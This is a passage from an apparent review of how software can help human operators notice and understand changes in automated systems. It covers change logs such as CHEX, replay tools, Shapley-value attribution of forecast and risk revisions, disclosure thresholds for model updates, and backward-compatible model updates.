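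*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* also challenges the way psychologists measure such failures. It reports that people who deny having noticed an unexpected object can still, as a group, give its location, colour and shape better than chance. Some of them were apparently being cautious when they said no. That study concerns unexpected objects, not changes, and caution can't explain the naval result, because DiVita and colleagues had people keep choosing until they found the changed object. For an operator the distinction may not matter much, since someone who half-notices a change and doesn't trust the impression will probably not act on it.

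### How CHEX works

Smallman and St. John developed a tool called CHEX (Change History EXplicit) for naval air defence, in which an operator watches a map of the aircraft around a ship for signs of a threat.

The software checks the data behind the map against simple rules, which St. John and Smallman call "trip wires". An aircraft can trip one by, for example, dropping below 10,000 feet, turning towards the ship or leaving a recognised air lane. Each time this happens, the software adds a row to a table beside the map, with the time, the aircraft's number and a few words describing the change. The user can sort the table by time, aircraft or type of change. Someone returning from a break might sort by type to find the most threatening changes first, while someone investigating a single aircraft would sort by aircraft.

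The software also links the table to the map. When the user selects a row, the software circles the aircraft on the map, shows its full data in a window, and highlights every other row about the same aircraft. Selecting an aircraft on the map also highlights its rows in the table.

The table sits beside the map because alerts on the map interfere with its use. A pop-up message covers part of the map and distracts the user even when its contents are trivial. Red circles around changed aircraft cover less, but they all look alike, so an operator who returns to find nine of them can't tell which to check first. With CHEX, nothing appears on the map until the user asks for it. However, the user has to look away from the map to read the table, and St. John and Smallman accept that frequent or long glances would harm the main task.

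They don't treat this layout as right for every job. They also built a version for people supervising a mission, which replaces the table with a row of icons showing each message's sender and topic. After interruptions, users could find what they had missed more easily with the icons than in a chat window. But in that task, putting new messages straight onto the map worked better than waiting for the user to select them.

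### The two experiments

The first CHEX experiment, from 2003, compared four displays. One group of undergraduates had only the map. A second also had a plain text table of changes in time order, with no link to the map. The third had that table plus red circles around the changed aircraft, and the fourth had CHEX. Some participants watched 13 aircraft and others 40. All of them had to find and identify the most threatening changes as quickly as possible, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic.

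With only the map, participants correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. Participants did better with the plain table, although they still had to match each row to a symbol on the map. Adding the circles brought no further improvement. On the crowded map, CHEX users identified changes 80% faster than people with no aid and 40% faster than people with circles, and the number of aircraft affected their performance much less than it affected the others'. After using CHEX, participants became more confident in their ability to do the task.

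St. John, Smallman and Manes, in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, then tested instant replay, which many people find more attractive than a table. An operator who has been away watches the missed period at high speed and sees events as they happened. The researchers expected replay to fail because it relies on ordinary observation, whose limits were the original problem.

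Thirty-five people, divided among five conditions, monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios. Each scenario contained 36 significant changes on average. About half were aircraft crossing a range ring towards the ship, which were the easiest to spot, and a quarter were new arrivals. The rest included sudden descents, increases in speed and turns towards the ship. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank without warning for 30 or 120 seconds while the aircraft kept moving.

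| Condition | What the participant had | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The current map and data on a selected aircraft | About 60% |
| Basic replay | A button that replayed events since the last interruption began, at 20 times normal speed | About 60% |
| Marked replay | The same replay, with a red triangle and a sound at each change | Nearly 80% |
| Map markers | No replay, but a red triangle that stayed on the aircraft until the user reported the change | Few missed |
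| CHEX | The linked table | 100% |

Basic replay did not help participants detect changes, and it took time. Participants using it needed 32 seconds on average to report a change that had happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid and 10 for CHEX users. Replaying a two-minute gap takes only six seconds, but 50 aircraft move at once in that time and five or six of them do something important. Participants still used the replay button about 30 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and their use did not decline over the session.

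The map markers show most clearly that noticing a change can be of little help. People with markers missed few changes but made more errors about what had changed than any other group. A triangle marked an aircraft that had changed, but people had to use its present state to guess what had happened. CHEX users made the fewest errors because the row described the change.

These results are strong evidence that people need help detecting changes, but weaker evidence for this particular table. The researchers decided in advance which changes were significant, and the table listed only those. The participants' whole task was to report these changes, so a CHEX user could more or less copy the answers from the table, and a perfect score is not very surprising. Detectors in a real system will miss some changes and list many trivial ones. Smallman and St. John set that problem aside, except to suggest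 that interviews with users could help set the rules. Real operators also have other work to do, and *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) found that a copy of CHEX harmed performance when people had other tasks.

### Replay and stories

The failure of replay is evidence against re-showing events and expecting the operator to spot the important ones. The experiment didn't test an account that selects events and explains their causes. Replay and narrative explanation both go through past events in order, but a replay shows everything that moved, at the same prominence, without explaining why. AIM's generator picks out a few events from the record and describes them in words. CHEX's success may owe a lot to selection and description, which a good story also has.

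One part of the result does carry over to a spoken story, which would take people extra time just as replay did. An operator can skim a table and stop at the third row, but has to wait for a narrator to reach the same event. AIM's first version partly avoided this delay by putting a table of events beside the narrator.

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues thought replay had done worse partly because of its design. They criticized the earlier tool for not highlighting events or letting users choose what to replay, though the first criticism doesn't apply to the marked version. Their own tool, for a person supervising four uncrewed aircraft, had a timeline with an icon for each event, such as a new threat or a change of route. In one version, clicking an icon showed the map as it stood at that moment. The other version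 also let the user play back a chosen stretch at about ten times normal speed.

Nine students tried the task, three of them without a replay tool. Six times in 35 minutes, they went to another room and spent about two minutes looking up addresses. Students with either version of the tool later reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without it. The group without the tool still had a list of messages with the critical ones in red, so an ordinary text log was evidently not enough to catch everything. With so few participants, the difference is only weak evidence that the tool helps.

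When an interruption ended in a situation with one sensible response, people with the tool tended to choose better but more slowly. (Scott and colleagues call the improvement in accuracy significant, although p = 0.102 just misses even their lenient threshold of 0.1.) Other situations had several possible responses, and the best one depended on what had happened during the interruption. For example, if a threat area had appeared across an aircraft's route and had been drifting south, the operator should send the aircraft round the north side. In these situations, the tool seemed to speed people up, but their decisions were no more accurate. Scott and colleagues say a main limitation was that the tool didn't help users relate past events to the current state of the system. Several users also found the timeline cluttered and wanted fewer icons.

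A later study in the same line of research tested an aid for mission commanders, who direct teams of operators flying uncrewed aircraft. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* reports that commanders with the aid recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately.

### The fuel example as a log

In the fuel example, a detour and a headwind together put a route out of an aircraft's range. A CHEX-style table could show it like this, with an invented time:

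| Time | Item | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Task | Offered → withdrawn |
| 14:02 | Aircraft range (wind forecast) | 100 km → 90 km |
| 14:02 | Route length (hazard report) | 80 km → 95 km |

An operator can read the table in a few seconds and is unlikely to blame the detour alone. The table also avoids the story's problem of which cause to put last. One row still has to be above the other, but their identical times show that the order means nothing.

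The table doesn't show that only the combination mattered. To work that out, the operator has to know the rule that compares route with range, then test each new figure against the other's old value. The arithmetic is easy for someone with a minute to spare, but it requires the old values as well as the new ones. Rows that read "route longer" and "range shorter" would fit CHEX's format of a few words per change, but the operator couldn't use them for this test. The table also doesn't show what would bring the task back.

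Trip wires make this harder. If a designer decides that operators needn't hear about changes of less than 20 km in a route or a range, neither the detour nor the wind will produce a row, and the operator will see a task withdrawn for no listed reason. A detector that monitored the spare range would catch the problem, but to write it the designer has to know in advance that route length and range matter together. In a system as large as AIM, nobody is likely to know all such pairs.

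Cascades cause the opposite problem of too many rows. One wind forecast could shorten the range of every aircraft in the area and withdraw several tasks, which would fill the table with changes that all have the same cause. St. John and Smallman's design principles are for detecting changes. They treat understanding a change, which includes fitting it into the situation and judging its consequences, as a separate, later stage.

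The radio relay example is harder for the table to handle than the fuel example. When an operator selects the row about the vehicle that left the fence, CHEX highlights the other rows about that vehicle, but not the rows about the aircraft that was flying out of radio range, which explain why the vehicle left. A designer could have the table highlight the changes that led to the selected one instead, but the software would then need a record of which change caused which, like the one AIM keeps for its narrator.

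## The case for calculating how much each cause contributed

A log shows an operator what changed but not how much each change mattered. On a third view, software should calculate an attribution for each cause, which is a number for how much that cause contributed to the change in the output. Ideally, the attributions add up to the whole change. They would help most when a lot has changed. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a hospital patient's record may gain dozens or hundreds of new entries between a doctor's visits. Even with a complete list of them, the doctor would still have to find the few that matter.

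### When the parts add up

In the fuel example, the spare range fell from 20 km to −5 km. The detour accounts for 15 km of the fall and the wind for 10 km. This division is exact because neither change alters the other's effect. An operator who knows these two figures and the starting figure of 20 km has nearly everything needed to understand the withdrawal.

In most systems, the effects of each cause alone don't add up to the total change. Suppose the planner calculated the fuel needed by multiplying distance by consumption. If the distance rises from 80 to 95 km and a headwind raises consumption from 1 to 1.2 litres per km, the fuel needed rises by 34 litres, from 80 to 114. The detour alone would have added 15 litres and the wind alone 16, for a total of 31. The other 3 litres come from flying the extra distance into the wind. They belong to both causes, and any way of dividing them between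 the two is a convention.

### When the output is yes or no

When an output has only two values, such as a task being offered or withdrawn, the shared part can be the entire change. If the software applies the detour first, the task stays on the list until the wind removes it, so the withdrawal is attributed entirely to the wind. If the software applies the wind first, the withdrawal is attributed entirely to the detour. The two updates arrived together, so there is no reason to prefer either order.

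The usual solution is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a profit among the people who earned it. The software adds the causes one at a time, notes how much the output moves when each one joins, and averages the results over every possible order. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) gives the formula, which for cause *i* out of *K* causes is:

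φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any set of the other causes, *v*(*S*) is the change in the output when only those causes apply, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those causes come before *i*. In the fuel example, each update contributes nothing when it comes first and the whole change when it comes second, so its average contribution is one half. In the version with litres, the average contributions are 16.5 litres for the detour and 17.5 litres for the wind.

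The Shapley value is the only way to divide a total among its causes that has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total (efficiency), causes with identical effects get equal shares (symmetry), and a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing (null player). If the output is the sum of two parts, each cause's share of the output is the sum of its shares of those parts (linearity).

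These properties are good for dividing a profit, but "half each" is a poor explanation of why a task was removed. For example, if the aircraft had started with a range of 88 km instead of 100 km, it would have had 8 km to spare, and either update alone would have removed the task.

| | 20 km to spare | 8 km to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Detour alone (15 km) | offered | withdrawn |
| Wind alone (10 km) | offered | withdrawn |
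| Both | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Shapley value | half each | half each |
| If only the wind forecast reverses | the task returns | the task stays off the list |

The operator should consider waiting for the wind to drop in the first case but not in the second, yet the attribution is the same in both. The two causes have identical effects on the list of tasks, so any method that gives such causes equal shares, and makes the shares sum to the total, must assign half to each.

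The software tries each update alone and both together to calculate the average, so it can report "Only both together would have done this" without further computation. That result is more useful than the average. Designers could also show the joint effect as a separate item, but this gets unwieldy with more causes, since ten causes have 1,013 combinations of two or more. Where the system has a figure like the spare range, it is simpler to divide that figure among the causes and show the operator the threshold.

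### Changes in a patient's risk

Hospital software often produces a risk score, which is easier to divide among causes than a yes or no. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, apply the Shapley value to the change in a score between two moments. They argue that doctors care more about the change than the level. A 40% risk of sepsis is reassuring if the risk was 70% an hour ago and alarming if it was 10%.

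The software first calculates the risk with the latest measurements and again without them, filling each gap with the last known value. It then adds the new measurements one by one in a random order and records how much each one changes the risk. It repeats this for 25 random orders, averages the changes for each measurement, and scales the averages so that they add up exactly to the total change. Trying every combination would be too slow, because 20 measurements have more than a million combinations. The final number for each measurement is positive if it raised the risk and negative if it lowered it.

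Kim and colleagues tested DeltaSHAP on two sets of intensive-care records, each covering about 40,000 stays. They removed the measurements that each method ranked highest or lowest and checked how much the predictions changed. DeltaSHAP came first on ten of 12 scores and took about 0.02 seconds per explanation. On one main score it beat the best rival by 62%. Using one random order of the measurements did almost as well as using 25 (22.1 against 22.6 on that score), so either the order rarely mattered much in these data or the score doesn't reflect its effect.

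The method considers only the latest measurements, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss delayed effects of earlier ones. *DynSurvX* (2026) considers the patient's whole history. It calculates a Shapley value for each series of measurements, then divides the series into time intervals to show when the data influenced a prediction of survival time. However, it explains a single prediction rather than the difference between two predictions.

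Hardt and colleagues tried a simpler way to make the contributions add up. Each time a measurement arrives, the software recalculates the risk and attributes the whole change to that measurement. This requires no averaging, but the result depends entirely on the order in which measurements arrive. In the fuel example, if the wind forecast had arrived one second after the hazard report, the software would have attributed the whole change to the wind.

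Another of their methods moves the measurements gradually from their old values to their new ones and adds up the model's sensitivity along the way. Suppose a patient's temperature has risen from 98°F to 102°F. Near 102°F, a small change in temperature might barely affect the risk, so a method that uses only the present value would give the fever little weight. The gradual method also covers the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the risk may change sharply.

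Some tools still explain the current prediction when the user needs to know why it changed. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes software that sends a red alert when a patient's risk of death is high or has risen sharply since the previous day, but its charts explain each day's prediction separately. A serious long-term illness could dominate both days' charts even if it contributed nothing to the rise. *Delta-XAI*, a framework from 2026, adapts 14 existing explanation methods to explain changes in predictions, which would let a hospital keep a method its staff already know.

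Even an exact attribution shows only what changed the model's score, which may not be what is making the patient ill. Hardt and colleagues found that a lung volume of 500 ml was associated with high risk, although 500 ml is normal. Staff take this measurement only from patients on a breathing tube, and they tend to set the ventilator to a fixed 500 ml in the more serious cases. An attribution could correctly show that this reading raised the score, but a doctor who tried to correct the lung volume would not be treating the cause of the risk.

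### Revisions to economic forecasts

Economists have a well-established way to divide a change in a forecast among the new data that caused it. A nowcast is an estimate of something happening now that official statistics will report only later, such as this quarter's economic growth. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York updates its nowcast every week, and *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) explains how the bank divides each revision among that week's data.

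The model first predicts every figure due for release. The "news" is the difference between the released figure and the prediction, and multiplying it by a weight gives its effect on the nowcast. In the New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* for November 8, 2019, the model expected a survey of service businesses to come in at 52.5, and the result was 54.7. The weight was 0.013, so the surprise of 2.2 added 0.029 percentage points to estimated growth. The effects of all the week's news add up to the week's revision. In one week of July 2023, according to the bank's blog Liberty Street Economics, weak manufacturing surveys and trade figures lowered the nowcast by 0.6 percentage points.

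Many operators would benefit from a system that measures how far a value differs from what was expected, instead of how much it has changed. An aircraft's range falls throughout a flight as it burns fuel, and a change log might keep listing the fall although the planner has already allowed for it, whereas the bank's method would count an expected fall as contributing nothing.

The bank also separates the effects of input changes from those of model updates. It re-estimates the model's parameters every quarter, and Almuzara and colleagues report that these and other adjustments to the model accounted for 6.8% of the nowcast's movement in 2014–2016 and 19.0% in 2021–2022. In their reconstruction of 2020, the estimate for the third quarter reached 51.0% at the start of July, and re-estimating the parameters then cut it to 27.0%. An operator could use the same kind of breakdown to decide whether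 to study the map or ask about the software.

Readers still need context for the numbers. In September 2017 the New York Fed's GDP nowcast for the third quarter fell by 0.8 points to 1.3%, mainly because of industrial production. *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast plummeted to 1.3% for Q3 of 2017* (Sengezer) quotes the bank's statement that Hurricane Harvey had caused part of the decline in manufacturing. The bank warned that the model probably overestimated the damage, because it is fully automated and nobody corrects it for exceptional events. The attribution was accurate, but readers also needed to know about the hurricane, much as the operator at the fence needed to know about the aircraft. The bank's weekly reports routinely include a few sentences beside the numbers. The *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for April 5, for example, attributes most of a 0.3-point rise to a manufacturing survey.

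Multiplying surprises by weights works only if the model has such weights. For a neural network, *Performance of long short-term memory artificial neural networks in nowcasting* (2022) describes a method that replaces each new figure in turn with last week's value and records how far the prediction moves. It then rescales these movements to add up to the total revision. In the fuel example, each cause would get half, because restoring either old value brings the task back. But if the aircraft had started with only 8 km to spare, restoring one old value would not bring the task back. Both causes would score zero, and because rescaling zero still gives zero, the operator would see a withdrawn task with no apparent cause.

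With language models, researchers can compare forecasts from just before and just after a piece of news. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for an AI agent that estimates inflation. In one case, the agent raised its estimate for March by about 0.3 percentage points after data on fuel stocks. Given the weight of gasoline in the price index, this implies an increase of about 10.4 points in expected gasoline inflation, so researchers can at least check whether the revision is plausible. But two releases came out on April 8, and both pointed towards higher inflation. Comparing forecasts from before and after both releases gives their combined effect but can't show how much each contributed.

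### Changes in the model itself

Suppose an overnight software update requires every aircraft to keep 25 km of range in reserve. The original task, with its 80 km route and 100 km range, disappears from the list even though neither figure has changed. Methods that divide the effect of new data among its causes can't explain this, because the data is the same. A useful explanation has to compare how the old and new versions of the software treat that data.

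Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, do this by subtraction. If φA(*x*) is the list of attributions that explains the old version's output for data *x*, and φB(*x*) is the list for the new version, the change is:

Δφ(*x*) = φB(*x*) − φA(*x*)

Each list records how far the output falls when one input at a time is replaced with a typical value. An input with a large positive difference supports the output more strongly in the new version than in the old.

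They compared 45 pairs of versions, using five kinds of model and three standard datasets. When the update was superficial, such as a different search procedure that finds the same answers, the attributions often stayed exactly the same. More fundamental updates changed them a lot. In the best case, the correlation between the size of the change in attributions and the size of the change in output was 0.998.

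However, the calculated contributions don't necessarily add up to the total change, because replacing one input at a time mishandles inputs that work in combination. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the sum missed the true change by 29.6 on average, while the total shift averaged only 36.2. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, the sum missed by 0.5. Hemmat and Fatemi treat a large miss as a warning to use another method, which is reasonable for a developer checking an update before release, but an operator in the middle of a mission is unlikely to have another method available.

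For the fuel reserve, the best explanation is probably the new rule, which requires range to exceed route by at least 25 km. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that works with rules of this kind. The tool represents a decision tree as linear conditions that users can query and compare.

One demonstration imitated retraining by splitting a census dataset in two and training a tree on each half to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The two trees gave almost the same rule for one person. Both predicted a lower income for someone over 30 with limited education and a small capital gain, but the limit on the capital gain moved from 5,095.5 to 5,119.0. The tool then combined the two sets of conditions to find the cases that the update affected. For a similar person with a capital gain of 5,100, the first tree would predict the higher income and the second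 the lower. The combined conditions identify the people whose results changed, while an attribution would show at most that capital gain now counts a little differently.

Rules also keep joint conditions together, and the tool accepts cases with some values left open. If a tree contained the fuel rule, an operator could fix the route at 95 km, leave the range open, and learn that the task returns when the range is 95 km or more. The same query works after an input change or a model update. But State and colleagues' tool works only on decision trees. For other models, they train a tree to imitate the original, and in one example the two agreed on 92.1% of cases. In the other 7.9%, the operator would get a clear rule for a prediction the system didn't make.

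### Calculating from a stored record

All these calculations require rerunning the system with something changed. AIM's record doesn't allow this because it contains only the messages between components, not the calculations inside them. The software in *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI* (Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich, 2024) also records the calculations, storing every input, parameter, intermediate value and operation that led to an output, and the links between them.

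To test the effect of one input, the software traces forward from that input and backward from the output, then recalculates only the steps that lie on both paths. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ordinary method would take more than 30 hours to explain one text-classification task with over 50,000 inputs. Across their tests, the new approach was up to 100,000 times faster, though it requires extra storage and some extra work while the system runs.

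Because the record includes the parameters, investigators can also use it to explain an old output after a model update, when the system that produced the output no longer exists. The record would also have given AIM's narrator a way to find out that the task in the fuel example would have survived either change alone.

The speed comes partly from leaving out items that hardly matter, which is risky when causes overlap. Zhang and colleagues define an item's contribution as the output minus what the output would be without that item. If the detour and the wind would each have removed the task on its own, taking out just one changes nothing, so each has a contribution of zero. Because the software recalculates as it prunes, it might drop one cause and keep the other. An operator who saw only the wind would wait for it to ease, but the task would not come back because of the detour.

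### Tests with people

None of these methods is supported by evidence from operators using it to make decisions. Kim and colleagues checked some of their attributions against medical knowledge, Hemmat and Fatemi leave human studies to future work, and Zhang and colleagues tested their method on computing tasks. State and colleagues offer worked examples and comparisons with other software. The New York Fed has published breakdowns of its forecast revisions for years, but Almuzara and colleagues assess how accurate the forecasts are, not whether readers understand the revisions.

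In a study by Hardt and colleagues, one intensive-care doctor and two medical students rated explanations for 40 alerts. Each alert concerned a patient whose predicted risk of death had risen by at least half since the morning round and was now at least 20%. Each method explained an alert by picking three new lab results or vital signs, and the raters judged whether these showed that the patient had got worse. They accepted 57% of the gradual method's choices, 52% of those made by a simple statistical ranking of recent results, and 24% of random choices. The gradual method's more elaborate calculation therefore gained little, if anything, over the simple ranking.

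The gradual method may have helped, for example, with one patient with suspected sepsis. A statistical method picked an oxygen level of 100%, which couldn't explain a rise in risk because the previous reading was also 100%. The gradual method picked two blood-pressure readings that were only slightly low by general standards but well below this patient's own normal. The raters found both readings convincing.

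The raters weren't treating these patients, and they had time to study the charts. Hardt and colleagues write that only a user study in a clinical setting can determine whether such explanations help doctors decide. They also used one model to raise the alerts and others to explain them, so a result the raters found convincing may not have been what triggered the alert.

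## The case for explaining fewer changes, at chosen moments

Stories, logs and attributions all take up some of the operator's time. A fourth view is that designers should first decide which changes are worth explaining, when, and to whom. Someone supervising a dozen vehicles can't study every adjustment the software makes, and most adjustments don't affect what the operator should do. Developers can set a threshold and announce only the changes that cross it, or they can provide explanations only when the operator asks. They can also reduce the need for explanations by making updates that disturb users less.

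### When the same data gives a different answer

Much of the thinking about selective explanation concerns model updates, which users often can't see. Developers need to update models because conditions drift away from those in the training data. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, for example, or a different population may move into the area. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users can't work out why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

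Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. The developer then updates the system, and it gives a different diagnosis for a second patient who matches the first in every relevant respect. The doctor can't assume that the newer diagnosis is better, because an update that improves a model overall can still make it worse for particular cases. A doctor who works at two hospitals could also get different diagnoses for matching patients on the same day, if each hospital has retrained its copy of the system on local data.

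The problem is worst for people who know the system well. They have learned when to rely on it and when to overrule it, and after an update they may be following an outdated mental model without realising it. Most explanation tools don't help, because they explain only the current version. Hatherley calls for explanations of why the system's output has changed. The version comparisons in the previous section are meant to provide these, but Hatherley expects such explanations to be approximate and to add to the user's mental load.

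One objection is that human advice also changes. A senior colleague may give different advice this year from last year, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can explain the change when asked, that human judgement is less likely to change sharply after a minor revision, and that one model may affect millions of decisions. The first reply applies to colleagues but not to guidelines, though Hatherley accepts that unexplained revisions cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to the rules on protective equipment caused confusion and distrust among doctors.

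Hatherley considers giving users an "update card" with each update, which would list changes in the model's accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. If the model changed every other day, developers and doctors could hardly keep up with writing and reading the cards. The cards would also describe the model in general, while the doctor wants to know about one patient. Hatherley concludes that in high-stakes work, a model simple enough for users to follow may often be the best choice.

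### A threshold for disclosure

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a method for deciding which updates to announce. They treat update opacity as a failure to get information to the people who need it, which can happen in three ways:

- The information doesn't exist in a usable form, because nobody logged the change or kept the relevant files.
- It exists, but the user can't get to it in time. It may be deep in a technical document or spread across several departments.
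- The user has it but can't make use of it, because it is too technical, too detailed or too abstract.

More documentation helps with the first failure but can easily make the third one worse.

Their method starts with a trustworthiness profile, a list of the qualities that a system needs in order to work correctly in its setting, each with a way of measuring it. The list might include accuracy, robustness to new kinds of data, security, and how well human oversight works. At any time *t*, the measurements form a list of numbers, *m*(*t*). A function *L* then sorts these lists into a few trustworthiness levels, so the system's level at time *t* is:

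*T*(*t*) = *L*(*m*(*t*))

In their simplest example, accuracy is the only quality considered, and boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9 divide it into three levels. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.92, the system stays at the top level, but a fall below 0.9 moves it down a level and calls for action, such as a reassessment or a return to the old version.

Many updates don't change the level, but some of these still change the system's behaviour enough to mislead users. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore add a rule for changes within a level. The developer measures the distance Δ between the current measurements and those at deployment, *m*(*t*₀), and announces the update if the distance exceeds a threshold ε:

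disclose if Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*)) > ε

One simple measure of distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes in all the measurements. Because the rule compares each version with the one at deployment, small changes can't add up past the threshold without an announcement. If the threshold is 0.05 and each update moves accuracy by 0.02 in the same direction, the third update triggers an announcement, even though no single update would.

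A fixed baseline doesn't account for users adapting to changes. Suppose accuracy for a group of patients moves 0.06 from its baseline, the developer announces this, and doctors get used to it. An update that returns accuracy to the baseline is just as large a change, but the rule triggers no announcement because there is no longer any difference from the baseline. Resetting the baseline after each announcement would probably solve this.

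Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the method with an imaginary system for emergency stroke care. It uses brain scans and clinical data to recommend treating a patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. After eight months of use, new firmware on the hospitals' scanners alters the data, so the developer retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly and the trustworthiness level stays the same. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its advice on borderline cases flips more often.

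Once the change crosses the threshold, doctors see a banner saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from earlier ones. With one click, they can open a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. Managers get a structured summary, and auditors get a full technical record because they need more detail than the banner provides. A doctor with a stroke patient has no time to read that record.

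The method depends heavily on what the developer measures. In the stroke example, overall performance barely changed, so a profile with only overall figures would have produced no banner. Someone had to decide before the update to track elderly patients separately. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest tracking subgroups and how often the system makes each recommendation. They leave the exact measurements and thresholds to each application, and they leave testing whether such notices help users to future work.

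Ferrario and Hatherley also imagine what could happen without a notice. Four days after the update, a doctor who doesn't know about it keeps a patient under observation who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The developer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley want users to acknowledge notices partly to provide that evidence. An acknowledgement shows who received the information, but a tired doctor can click on a banner without taking it in, and might then be blamed for relying on a change that nobody had properly explained.

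### Legal duties when a system changes

In the stroke example, the update doesn't trigger a new legal assessment. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, whose purpose affects people's safety or rights. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, for example by extending a diagnostic tool to a new group of patients, or if it affects compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. A system that continues to learn can change without a new assessment if the provider defined and documented those changes in advance.

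For smaller changes, the provider still has to keep technical documentation, monitor the system in use, and give adequate instructions to the organisations that use it. But a provider could do all this without the operator learning why the advice has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley designed their threshold for these permitted changes. The US Food and Drug Administration has a comparable framework for medical software, in which developers specify in advance the kinds of change they expect to make and how they will keep the software safe and effective.

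The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety legislation already regulates. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a system like AIM.

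### Updates that disturb users less

A developer can try to make an update less disruptive instead of explaining it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) borrowed the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where a new version of a component should still work with older software. They applied it to users, whose knowledge of when to trust the system should still be valid after an update. In their example, a doctor uses a model that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital, and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts the model in cases where it fails.

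Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If *h*₁ is the old version and *h*₂ the new one:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (cases that both *h*₁ and *h*₂ get right) / (cases that *h*₁ gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Suppose the old version got 80 of 100 cases right, and the new version gets 85 right, including only 70 of the original 80. Its score is 70/80, or 0.875, and a user who relied on the old version's strengths will run into ten new errors.

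To study the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they sorted objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and paying for a sure answer earned nothing for that round. Someone who always accepted Marvin's advice would break even on average, so to make money players had to learn when it was wrong, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players earned more than they would have without the update if the remaining errors were all of the old kind (only *small* blue squares, say), but less if Marvin started to make new kinds of error, because they had to learn the pattern again.

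Players found out immediately whether each decision was right. An operator may not learn for hours, if ever, that a route was a poor choice, so operators probably take longer than players to adapt to an update.

Ordinary training does nothing to stop an updated model from making errors that the previous version didn't make. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The second version always performed better, but its compatibility score, the share of the first version's correct cases that it also got right, ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. Few real updates involve such a large jump in data, so these scores may be unusually low.

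Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which is high when the model makes confident errors. To raise the compatibility score, Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

*L*c = *L* + λ*D*

*D* is the same loss computed only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. With a moderate weight, compatibility improved and accuracy fell only slightly. Raising the weight further removed more of the accuracy gain that the update was supposed to bring.

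*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting updates to each user, since a new error disrupts only the people who deal with that kind of case. In one set of results, the best personalised models improved the trade-off by about 13% on average, but the gains varied widely between users. In a control room, personalised models could give two operators different advice from the same data, which would make it harder to hand over a shift.

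A developer can calculate a compatibility score only where the right answers are known. Hatherley points out that doctors have no universally agreed test for sepsis, so a score for a sepsis model would be hard to trust. An update with a perfect score can still surprise operators, because the system's answers will change in cases it used to get wrong. An operator who has learned to overrule the system in those cases may keep doing so after it improves.

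### Explanation on request

Users who can ask for explanations decide for themselves what they need to know, so the developer doesn't have to set a threshold by guessing. Mor Vered and colleagues reported an experiment on this at Madumal and colleagues' workshop, in which 36 students supervised uncrewed vehicles in a simulated surveillance mission. A planning system recommended two plans, and the student had to pick the better one or reject both. On-screen tabs showed the levels of information in Vered's scale, from the system's input to its predictions. Students went through this information in a fixed order in one version and opened whatever they wanted in the other.

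| | On request | Fixed order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 55.0% | 50.6% | 0.31 |
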